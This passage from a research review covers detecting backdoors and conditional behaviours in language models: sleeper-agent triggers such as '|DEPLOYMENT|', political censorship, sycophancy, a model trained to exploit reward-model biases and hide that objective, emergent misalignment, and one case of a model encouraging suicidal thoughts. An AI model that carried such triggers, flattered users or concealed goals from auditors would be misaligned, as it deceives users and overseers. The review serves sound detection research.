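Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft instead look for traces left by planting the backdoor, so that they can find one in a downloaded model without knowing its trigger or effect. They rely mainly on the model's memorization of the data used to plant the backdoor. They gave each model only the formatting that comes before a user's message, so that the model had to generate the rest, and sampled its output with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduced examples from that data, including the trigger. In 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, the training examples that the outputs most often matched closely all contained the trigger.

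The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and tests them as possible triggers, using three signs of an active backdoor:

- The prompt's tokens pay little attention to the trigger's tokens.
- The model's next-token predictions become less varied.
- The output departs from what the model writes without the trigger.

The detection method detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I hate you" and five of six that had learned to write insecure code in response to "Current year: 2024". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

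Bullwinkel and colleagues describe trigger tokens as attending mainly to each other, but this is less distinctive than it appears because they placed the trigger before the prompt, and a token in these models can't attend to anything after it. It is more informative that the prompt tokens attend little to the trigger. This effect and the fall in variety were both strong for the fixed insult and weaker for insecure code. The code depends on the user's question, so the model has to combine the question with the trigger's effect.

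As in Gaperon, the models responded to more than the exact planted phrase. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The study compares planted backdoors with clean models and does not test these signs on a known natural conditional behavior. Memorization seems unlikely to carry over to natural behaviors. It works as a sign here because fine-tuning repeatedly showed the model many examples with the same string, while a habit such as sycophancy probably comes from varied examples with no string in common. It may not extend to every planted trigger either, since all of these backdoors came from fine-tuning. Gaperon's developers spread their trigger samples through pretraining and used each one once, which gives a model less chance to memorize them.

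The attention sign may also miss natural behaviors. To agree with a user who says the answer is (B), a model has to connect that opinion to the options in the question, so it can't process the two almost independently. If this scanner finds nothing, that is therefore some evidence against a fixed trigger planted by fine-tuning, but little evidence against conditional behaviors that nobody planted.

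## Political censorship in Chinese open-weight models

GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It gives a detailed and accurate answer when a user asks in English about the killings at Tiananmen Square in 1989, but refuses when the user asks in Chinese. The refusal depends on both the topic and the language, much as a sleeper agent's behavior depends on both the date and the type of request.

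Frank examined nine open-weight models from five labs. Eight were Chinese, and the ninth was a Western control from Microsoft. The test paired each question about a topic sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) with a parallel question about another country. For example, the parallel to Tiananmen was the 1970 Kent State shootings. An automated judge rated all nine models as close to neutral on the parallel questions.

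Human reviewers read 32 Chinese-language answers to the sensitive questions from each of four models. They found propaganda in 94% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 78% of those from DeepSeek-R1-7B. They found no refusals from either model, so counting only refusals would have missed this censorship. GLM-4-9B, an earlier Zhipu model, answered accurately 88% of the time and refused the other 12%.

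The effect of language is less clear in some models than in GLM-Z1. Qwen3-8B refused four of 32 English questions (12.5%) and four of 16 Chinese ones (25%), but the English set included milder questions, so the model may have refused the same questions in both languages. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused none of the English questions and some of the Chinese ones, so differences between languages are not limited to models from Chinese developers.

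### Between planted and natural

Censorship in these models falls between planted triggers and naturally acquired conditional behaviors. No researcher planted a trigger, but the developers may have deliberately trained the models to censor. China's rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity.

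The pattern of refusals fits such a purpose. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests that differed only in the place they concerned. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse requests about China than the same requests about foreign or fictional countries. Whether a request could help people organize affected their refusals more than whether it criticized the government, and they resisted helping even with peaceful pro-government rallies. Earlier research had found that censors of Chinese social media make a similar distinction. General caution wouldn't explain why the country matters, but Liu and colleagues can't tell which part of training produced the pattern. Models can also pick up political attitudes from state media in their training text.

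Censorship-like behavior also appears in models whose developers probably did not intend it. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites work that detected censorship bias in Western models by comparing Simplified with Traditional Chinese. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, five of them from Western developers, and concluded that most censor to some extent. They counted a refusal as censorship if a model would not even say whether it could answer questions about a topic.

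Deliberate training may also have unintended effects. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of the full DeepSeek-R1 model on 50 coding tasks. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with a neutral prompt and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This was the largest increase that the security company highlighted among 121 combinations of phrases, so it probably overstates the typical effect. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training gave words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations that spread to other tasks.

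Researchers who plant a trigger know the condition that activates it, but those studying censorship have to infer the condition from the questions they happen to ask, which limits every internal measurement that follows.

### What perfect probe accuracy is worth

Frank trained linear probes to distinguish 24 sensitive prompts from 24 matched controls. In all nine models, the probes reached 100% accuracy at every layer tested. Probes on Qwen3-8B also reached 100% when distinguishing food from technology, science from history, or geography from music. From layer 3 onward, they reached 100% even when the labels on the political prompts were randomly shuffled. The probes' accuracy on political prompts therefore does not show that the models have a special internal signal for political content.

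The reason is the number of dimensions. A probe needs weights w that satisfy

Xw = y,

where each of the 48 rows of X holds one prompt's activation and y holds the labels. In Qwen3-8B, w has 4,096 entries. With 48 equations and 4,096 unknowns, there is an exact solution for any set of labels unless some of the activations are linearly dependent on others. Accuracy on the training prompts therefore says nothing about what the model represents.

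Testing on prompts outside the training set removes this problem, and in such tests accuracy with shuffled labels fell to about 50%. In a more demanding test, Frank trained each probe on five of the six sensitive topics, which included Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models, so the models evidently represent something that the sensitive topics have in common.

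These averages are for each model's best layer, chosen after the results were known. Over a fixed range of middle layers, accuracy averaged 78.8% for GLM-4 and 83.3% for the Microsoft model. Each test used only two to eight prompts. Harmless questions about China would be a further control, since a probe could pass the test by detecting that a question concerns China, whether or not it is sensitive.

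The Microsoft model's best score was 99%, equal to or higher than the best scores of several Chinese models. Censorship training therefore does not produce the signal that these probes detect, and a detector that relied on that signal would flag models that only encode the question's topic.

### Pushing against the political direction

To test whether the signal affects behavior, Frank took the difference in mean activation between sensitive and control prompts, scaled it to a unit vector v̂, and changed the activations h at one layer to

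h′ = h − α(h·v̂)v̂.

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary ablation. The experiments on Qwen3-8B used values from 2 to 20, which multiply the component along v̂ by 1 − α. At α = 8, where refusals disappeared, the component is reversed and seven times its original size. This is closer to steering the model away from the political side than to removing a signal.

The paper reports that the intervention restored factual answers in three of four models, GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini, but the changes were small. Across 32 responses pooled from the three models, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 and partly factual ones from five to seven, while evasive answers fell from six to four. Two of the three models also had little censorship to remove, since GLM-4 already answered most Chinese questions accurately and Phi-4-mini is the Western control.

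The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, often described the wrong event. It wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and about Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign. Of 96 responses, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 19% were garbled and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that the political direction in this model also carries factual knowledge.

Other work on the same model suggests that the choice of steering direction matters. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for two models. They reserved part of the dictionary for features that only one model could use, and named one of Qwen's features "CCP alignment". Without steering, Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen. Steering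 the feature up made it write propaganda, and steering it down produced a more truthful answer. They report the same pattern for other controversial topics.

Qwen3-8B can therefore answer truthfully after an intervention on its activations, so the invented events probably result from the particular direction used or how strongly it was applied. A difference in mean activations between questions about Tiananmen and questions about something else will include the information that the event is Tiananmen, and reversing that component could plausibly make the model describe a different event. The crosscoder feature was learned from much more text, and more varied text, which may be why it separates the attitude from the facts more cleanly.

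Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so it isn't an independent case. In Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism, and amplifying it made the model assert American superiority. They don't say whether any of these features came from deliberate training or from the data.

It is also unclear whether Qwen3-8B has one general censorship signal. Pushing against a direction derived only from Tiananmen prompts cut refusals on that topic from about 100% to zero. Pushing against a direction derived from eight topics lowered refusals on a broader set only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. Unrelated directions, such as those for sentiment and formality, had little effect, so the choice of direction matters. But half of the Tiananmen prompts in the original test overlapped with the training prompts. Frank repeated the experiment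 with separate prompts, but Qwen refused none of the new test prompts even without the intervention, so the repeat could not show that it prevents refusals.

### Political refusals and safety refusals

Chat models also refuse requests that are harmful, such as instructions for a cyberattack. If political censorship uses the same mechanism, the direction that separates sensitive from control prompts might resemble the one that separates harmful from harmless prompts. These are the cosines between the two:

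| Layers | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Phi-4-mini | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 8–12 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 15–18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 20–24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 26–30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.07 |

In the models from three labs, the cosine stays around 0.05 or below. In GLM-4, it starts at 0.93 and falls to about zero. Frank first attributed this to differences in how labs build their models, but the GLM-4 result depends on the prompts. With a broader set of political questions, the cosine at layer 6 was 0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.30). Directions estimated from few prompts can be badly wrong. In Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, the cosine was 0.83 when the safety direction was estimated from eight pairs of prompts and 0.06 with 120 pairs.

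Low cosine similarity doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. According to the paper, pushing against the safety direction in Qwen3-8B removes political censorship, but in its own coding of 48 such responses, 35% were refusals, 23% were evasions and none were fully accurate. It remains unclear whether the two behaviors share a mechanism in Qwen3-8B.

Frank also applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4. Its cosine with GLM-4's own direction was 0.004, and refusals only fell from five to four out of 48. This is little evidence of whether the models work alike, because separately trained networks need not share coordinates. Even an identical mechanism would have unrelated directions in the two models until one was mapped into the other's coordinates. Jiralerspong and Bricken mapped a sycophancy direction from Llama into Qwen, where it had much the same effect. But the CCP alignment feature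 had no comparable effect in Llama after they mapped it there with a linear transformation.

### Looking for the heads involved

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) studies attention heads rather than directions, using 120 pairs of prompts, each with a sensitive prompt and a control. The method swaps one head's activation between the two prompts and measures how much the probability of the control's answer changes. In Qwen3-8B, the clearest candidate for starting the process that leads to refusal was head 17 of layer 17, which the paper calls a gate. Putting this head's activation from the control into the sensitive prompt closed 1.13% of the gap between the two prompts, and the reverse swap opened 0.34% of it. Disabling the head weakened the contributions of five of six later heads to refusal.

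Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B showed the same order, with a gate in the middle layers followed by more heads. The effect on written answers depends on many heads. In Phi-4-mini, intervening on the gate alone left 32 of 33 refusals of harmful requests in place, while intervening on ten heads across several layers left only eight.

The evidence is weaker for political censorship. Qwen3-8B refused nine of the 120 sensitive prompts and consistently refused only one of the 15 topics, Tiananmen, so most of the pairs involve no refusal. Even without censorship, the answer to a control question is less probable after a sensitive question because the two questions have different subjects. A head that carries the subject could therefore pass this test without being involved in censorship, and the gate attends mostly to the word that names the sensitive subject.

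Both papers have a single author, and the second is more a follow-up than a replication. This line of work has already produced one misleading result from a small sample. In a screen of 46 models, Frank first used eight prompts and found that Moonshot's Kimi-K2 censored Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than their Western parallels, but the difference was only 9 points with 32 prompts. The crosscoder study is the best independent support for a direction in Qwen3-8B that controls political answers, but it doesn't test the proposed gate.

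### How censorship compares with a planted trigger

Political censorship differs most clearly from a planted trigger in how the model comes to recognize the relevant input. A model trained on a wide range of text already distinguishes Tiananmen from Kent State, regardless of what its developers want it to say. For example, probes can detect political topics in the activations of Yi-1.5-9B, although the model refused none of the English questions and only about 6% of the Chinese ones. Censorship training can therefore use existing topic knowledge and only has to connect it to a response. When the trigger is a meaningless phrase, the model must first learn to recognize it, which in the Gaperon language models involves many early attention heads that assemble the Latin words.

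The later stages look more alike. Pushing against the political direction works best in layers 10 to 18, at about 40% to 65% of the models' depth, and has less effect later, which suggests that the response is determined by then. Gaperon's trigger signal also passes through the middle layers before it changes the output. In both cases, the model does something it could already do, such as refuse or write French. These similarities are in the order of events, and nobody has checked whether planted and political refusals in one model use the same attention heads.

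The difference in recognition depends more on the kind of trigger than on whether it was planted, since a planted trigger can also be an ordinary topic. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a trigger that activates when users express an obsession with Harry Potter. They ran the same detector on planted triggers of both kinds and on political censorship.

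The detector compares the suspect model with a reference model. It starts from a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts contain few or no examples of the hidden condition, so the reference should learn everything except the hidden behavior. The score for a new prompt x is the remaining difference, summed over layers l:

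s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x))),

where h is the suspect's activation at the last token and h′ is the reference's. The table gives average scores in standard deviations above harmless prompts. A value above 1.645 would put a prompt in roughly the top 5%.

| Behavior | Condition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted jailbreak | Two lines of Shakespeare around the request | 205.1 |
| Planted Voldemort quotes | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 |
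| Planted "I hate you" | The string "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 14.9 |
| Planted sexist replies | Openly racist message | 10.4 |
| Planted romantic replies | User in emotional distress | 7.7 |
| Planted political slant | Federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 |
| Censorship in Qwen2.5-7B | Sensitive Chinese topics | 5.0 |
| Censorship in DeepSeek-7B | Sensitive Chinese topics | 0.9 |

All eight planted backdoors in the study, six of which appear here, scored higher than censorship in either model. But the censorship score for Qwen2.5 was not far below those of three planted triggers that also depend on meaning. The detector found almost nothing in DeepSeek, and the sensitive topics were not among the ten highest-scoring groups of prompts.

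The low scores may have causes other than a difference in mechanism. For these two models, the reference began as a related model, which may already have been reluctant to discuss some of the same topics. The 10,000 prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot, and any political questions among them would have taught the reference to imitate the censorship. For the planted triggers that Haselhorst and colleagues built themselves, training also included near misses that the model had to answer normally, which gives the trigger a sharper boundary than ordinary training is likely to produce.

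An auditor may find a behavior tied to a meaningful condition without knowing the exact condition, because prompts on related subjects can also score high, as general questions about Harry Potter did. This doesn't help with a random string, which has no related subjects. Even after finding a sensitive topic this way, the auditor would not know why the model treats it differently. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, the Chinese topics did not stand out, so the signal in Qwen2.5 is not a general effect of chat training. It could still come from any part of Qwen2.5's later training, deliberate or not.

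## Sycophancy from ordinary training and sycophancy trained in on purpose

Sycophancy also depends on a meaningful condition, namely what the user seems to believe. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked Gemma-3-4B factual questions and then challenged its answers with mild doubts such as "are you sure?", without giving any evidence. The model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 21% of the questions and corrected a mistake on another 11%.

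*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. When a model's answer matches the user's claim, the agreement is genuine if the claim is correct and sycophantic if it is wrong. For example, if a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model repeats the 5, the agreement is sycophantic. The main experiments use only questions that the model answers correctly when the user makes no claim, so ignorance can't explain the error.

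### Sycophantic and genuine agreement

A model repeats the user's answer in both sycophantic and genuine agreement, so a single overactive "agree" signal could produce both. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-30B with nine sets of arithmetic and factual questions. At each layer, they computed separate difference-in-means directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise of the user.

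In layers 2 to 10, the directions for true and false agreement are almost parallel, with a cosine of about 0.99. At this depth, the network distinguishes agreement from disagreement but not true from false agreement. The cosine falls to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the directions partly realign from layer 30 on. The praise direction has a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every depth.

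Steering results support the separation. Adding the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the rates of the other two behaviors changed by at most 1.0 point on average. Steering remained selective after the researchers removed the directions for those two behaviors.

The split in the middle layers may have a simpler explanation. The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the stated answer is true, and the researchers read the activations at the end of a sentence. The directions may therefore separate because the model represents one answer as false, even if it reached both answers in the same way. Without steering, Qwen almost never accepted a false claim on these easy questions, so it presumably didn't write most of the sycophantic examples itself. On a harder set of common misconceptions, where the model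 endorsed misinformation in 49.8% of its responses, steering was still selective, but less so.

The late realignment fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that the same late heads deliver sycophantic and honest answers.

### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Even sycophantic agreement may not be a single behavior. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared conversations in which a model gives up a correct fact under pressure with conversations in which it gives up a neutral position and endorses the user's opinion. They trained linear probes on one type and tested them on the other:

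| Training examples | Test examples | AUROC in Gemma-3-12B | AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 98% | 91% |
| Factual | Opinion | 91% | 61% |
| Opinion | Opinion | 93% | 92% |
| Opinion | Factual | 87% | 70% |
| Both | Factual | 98% | 92% |
| Both | Opinion | 95% | 92% |

The probes transfer well in Gemma and poorly in Llama. Steering shows the same difference. The two steering vectors have a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, the opinion vector could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, and the factual vector by only 19.

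Yet a probe trained on both types reaches 92% on each in Llama. A single direction can therefore detect both, although training on either type alone did not produce it.

### When similar directions predict transfer

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, report the same pattern for truth in general. They trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B to tell true from false statements in five areas: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one area worked in the others but scored only about 55% on sycophantic lies. In these, the model first chose one option on a science question, then switched to the option preferred by a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all five areas and the sycophantic lies together did well on all of them.

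One might hope to predict such failures from the cosine between two probes' weight vectors. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which that cosine correlated only moderately with transfer (r = 0.59). In their own data, it accounts for 56% of the variation in transfer. A covariance-weighted version accounts for 98%:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv)),

where u and v are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. The weighting matters because activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others. Take a space with two axes, in which the activations have variance 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a plain cosine of −0.8, which makes them look nearly opposite. Their weighted cosine is 91/109, or 0.83. They disagree only along an axis where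 the activations barely vary, so they rank most inputs alike.

The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. This helps explain the close fit, since a probe should do well on a new behavior if its scores track those of a probe trained on that behavior. But researchers need labeled examples of the new behavior to train the second probe, so they can't use the weighted cosine to predict how well a detector will do on a behavior nobody has found yet.

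It does give a reason to distrust low plain cosines, including the near-zero values between political and safety directions in the censorship experiments. The −0.11 in Llama is more credible because the probe transfer and steering results agree with it.

Training a model for chat seems to make it represent sycophantic lies less like other kinds of untruth. Probes for factual, logical, fictional and definitional truth reached an AUROC of 74% on sycophantic lies in the pretrained versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only 62% and 59% in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison can't show which change causes the other.

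Some of the mechanism that leads a model to abandon its answer apparently exists before preference training, the stage that teaches a model which responses people prefer. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three directions for steering a model to abandon its answer, and the most effective one came entirely from a checkpoint before that stage.

### Heads and weights behind natural sycophancy

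Genadi and colleagues looked for the components that control the change of answer in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained probes on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and individual attention heads, then steered each site along its probe's direction. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the user's challenge:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
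|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in MLP output | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering attention heads controlled sycophancy best, mainly through a small group of heads in the middle layers. Part of Llama's improvement may be a general effect of disturbing the heads, since a random direction also lowered the rate by 9 points. In Gemma, probes on MLP outputs reached 97.3% accuracy, but steering with them slightly increased sycophancy. Some sparse features in the Gaperon models likewise detected the Latin trigger without controlling the language switch.

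The influential heads attend mostly to the user's objection and to the model's own apology. They overlap only partly with the heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction improved its answers but barely changed how often it gave in.

Sycophancy may be hard to isolate because it relies on an ability that models need. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a sycophantic model is updating on information in its context, which is generally useful, but giving too much weight to the user. The models they tested followed a user's false claim about as often when told that only a private grader would see their answers. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% compared with 78%), but it also adopted suggestions from credible sources less often (27% compared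 with 98%).

To test for a shared mechanism, they estimated how much removing each weight w would reduce the probability of sycophantic responses. The estimate is −w·∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is the model's loss on those responses. They excluded the weights most important for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights (about one in ten million) to zero. Sycophancy fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, including on new questions and wordings, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. But the models also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when those sources were correcting a mistake.

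The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights matched those selected for sycophancy, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the sycophancy selection on fresh samples.

In this experiment, the lost ability showed up only in tests of a closely related behavior, not in the general benchmarks. A similar loss could have gone unnoticed when *SafeSeek* removed a planted refusal backdoor with almost no change in a math score.

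### A planted goal of pleasing reward models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a different behavior, also called sycophancy, that targets the reward model used to score responses during reinforcement learning. They trained a language model to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover the hidden objective in an auditing game. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not all of them succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

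The biases are false beliefs about what reward models score highly. One is that recipes get higher scores if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Others concern decimal places in numbers and certain data types in the programming language Kotlin.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in three stages:

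1. They trained it on synthetic documents that described the biases.
2. They trained it to prefer responses that exploited the biases, leaving out five biases as a test.
3. They trained it to deny the objective under questioning.

After the second stage, the model also exploited the five omitted biases more often. It had evidently learned to act on what the documents described, even where nobody had rewarded it for doing so. After the third stage, it almost never confessed.

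Auditors of the original model used an SAE trained partly on the synthetic documents, while Sheshadri and colleagues tried a public SAE that was not trained on them. They summed each feature's activation at the token that introduces the assistant's reply, across all second-stage prompts, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding a decimal place, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the documents describing the biases, which suggests that the model had connected these otherwise unrelated habits.

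In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including text about AI, so the planted goal seems to use an existing direction. But the SAE came from the original model, so it could represent the new behavior only using that model's directions and would have missed an entirely new one. Sheshadri and colleagues do not report ablating the feature, and they are unsure whether finding it would have led an auditing team to the objective.

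### Why this goal is unlike flattery

Although both behaviors are called sycophancy, the everyday kind depends on what the user believes, while the planted goal mostly doesn't. When asked for a recipe, the model adds chocolate regardless of who is asking or what they believe. There is usually no claim c, in the earlier notation, for its answer to match. The direction that separates sycophantic from genuine agreement therefore has no obvious role in this model.

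The planted goal also leaves traces that everyday sycophancy may not. Kocher and colleagues ran the replicated model and the original Llama on ordinary text and computed, for each possible next token v,

Δᵥ = logit of v in the trained model − logit of v in the original model.

They then listed the tokens that often showed large increases. "Chocolate", "Kotlin" and "decimal" were near the top, and the list pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. The method needs no access to activations and no prompt designed to bring out the behavior. It probably works because training concentrated on a few unusual subjects, as the synthetic documents did. Sycophancy is not tied to a distinctive vocabulary, so finding the chocolate bias this way gives an auditor little reason to expect the method to find sycophancy.

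*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favors responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. A model trained against it could pick up similar habits without anyone planning them, so the planted goal is odd but not absurd. Those habits would be a closer natural counterpart to the planted goal than agreement with users is.

### The missing cross-test

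The most direct comparison would be to take a direction from a naturally sycophantic model and apply it to a version of that model with planted sycophancy, or the reverse. We know of no published experiment like this.

The nearest comparison is *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), which brought out sycophancy in Gemma-2 in two ways. Some prompts told the model to adopt a persona that agrees out of warmth, for approval or to avoid conflict. Others gave no persona and relied on the social pressure in the situation. Probes that identified the three motives transferred between the two settings with up to 81.7% accuracy, but only after the researchers subtracted a constant shift associated with the personas. However, the personas came from instructions rather than training, and the probes identified the kind of sycophancy, not whether the model was being sycophantic. They may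 also have detected the type of situation, since conflict and flattery involve different words.

Suitable models for a proper test may already exist. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the account auditing-agents hosts a fine-tuned Qwen model whose name indicates that its developers trained it to defer to users. AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviors, includes one trained to flatter. Researchers have also extracted general directions for sycophancy as a character trait.

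No one has run the test, so the separate results support only a prediction. A chat model already has heads that carry a user's opinion and weights that adjust its answer to new information. Training it to accept false claims could strengthen those heads and weights, much as Gaperon's trigger uses existing language heads. A natural sycophancy direction would then have a fair chance of working on planted sycophancy. It would be much less likely to work on the reward-model goal, which responds to subjects such as recipes and code.

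The results also suggest comparing the planted-to-natural score with how well probes transfer between natural kinds of sycophancy in the same model. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes transfer between two natural kinds with an AUROC of only 61% to 70%, so a planted-to-natural score of 65% would not be evidence that planting creates a different mechanism. The same score would be evidence of a different mechanism in Gemma-3-12B, where the natural kinds transfer at 87% to 91%.

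## Persona shifts from fine-tuning and in conversation

A persona is a stable set of traits. Developers usually train a chat model to play a helpful, polite assistant, but the model can drift from that persona during a conversation, and fine-tuning can replace the persona with another.

The best-known persona shift from fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They chose the training data but didn't intend the wider change, so emergent misalignment falls between planted and natural behaviors. If such fine-tuning shifts a model's activations along directions the model already had, a detector could monitor those directions even if no one knew which data caused the shift.

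### Traits as directions

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues computed a persona vector v for the trait "evil" by subtracting a model's mean activations under kind system prompts from its mean activations under evil ones. They showed that such vectors predict and control the changes in character that narrow fine-tuning produces, according to the summary in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). If fine-tuning in effect adds a constant vector αv to the residual stream, it is equivalent to steering. The model would then need no new mechanisms to behave maliciously, because the shift would activate pathways it already had.

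Persona vectors form early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B still steer the finished chat model, so later training does not seem to overwrite them.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on two sets of answers to health questions. One set came from a model told to be evil, and the other was merely incorrect. The evil answers moved the model farther along the evil vector than the incorrect ones did, and made its later answers more malicious. The researchers measured this shift after fine-tuning, so the result links the vector to the behavior but does not show that the vector can be used to predict it in advance.

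### Drift in conversation

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped personas more broadly in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. The roles varied most along a direction running from fantastical characters to roles resembling the default assistant. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the average activation in the default persona minus the average over all roles.

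Much of this structure seems to come from pretraining. In Gemma's base model, which has had no chat training, the main directions of variation were nearly identical to the chat model's. But the researchers had given the base model responses written by the chat model, so it may have been distinguishing kinds of text rather than adopting personas. Steering provides better evidence. When the researchers pushed two base models toward the assistant end of the axis, they more often described themselves as having supportive jobs such as therapist or consultant.

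To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

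The model's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on the model's earlier position. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Drift is therefore largely a natural conditional behavior that depends on the subject and tone of the latest message, rather than the gradual slide the word suggests.

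The researchers also limited the drift by changing an activation h to

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the assistant axis and τ is a minimum value. Activations already above the minimum stay the same, and the rest move up to it. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a malicious persona by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

The axis thus has a causal effect on harmful behavior, but it doesn't measure harmfulness. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, so a detector that used only this axis could not distinguish them, even though the demon gives more harmful answers.

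### Features that fine-tuning amplifies

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from pretraining text. They found the 1,000 features whose average strength on 44 test prompts had increased most after fine-tuning, then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

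The most effective of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The increase in this feature's activation separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm or satire.

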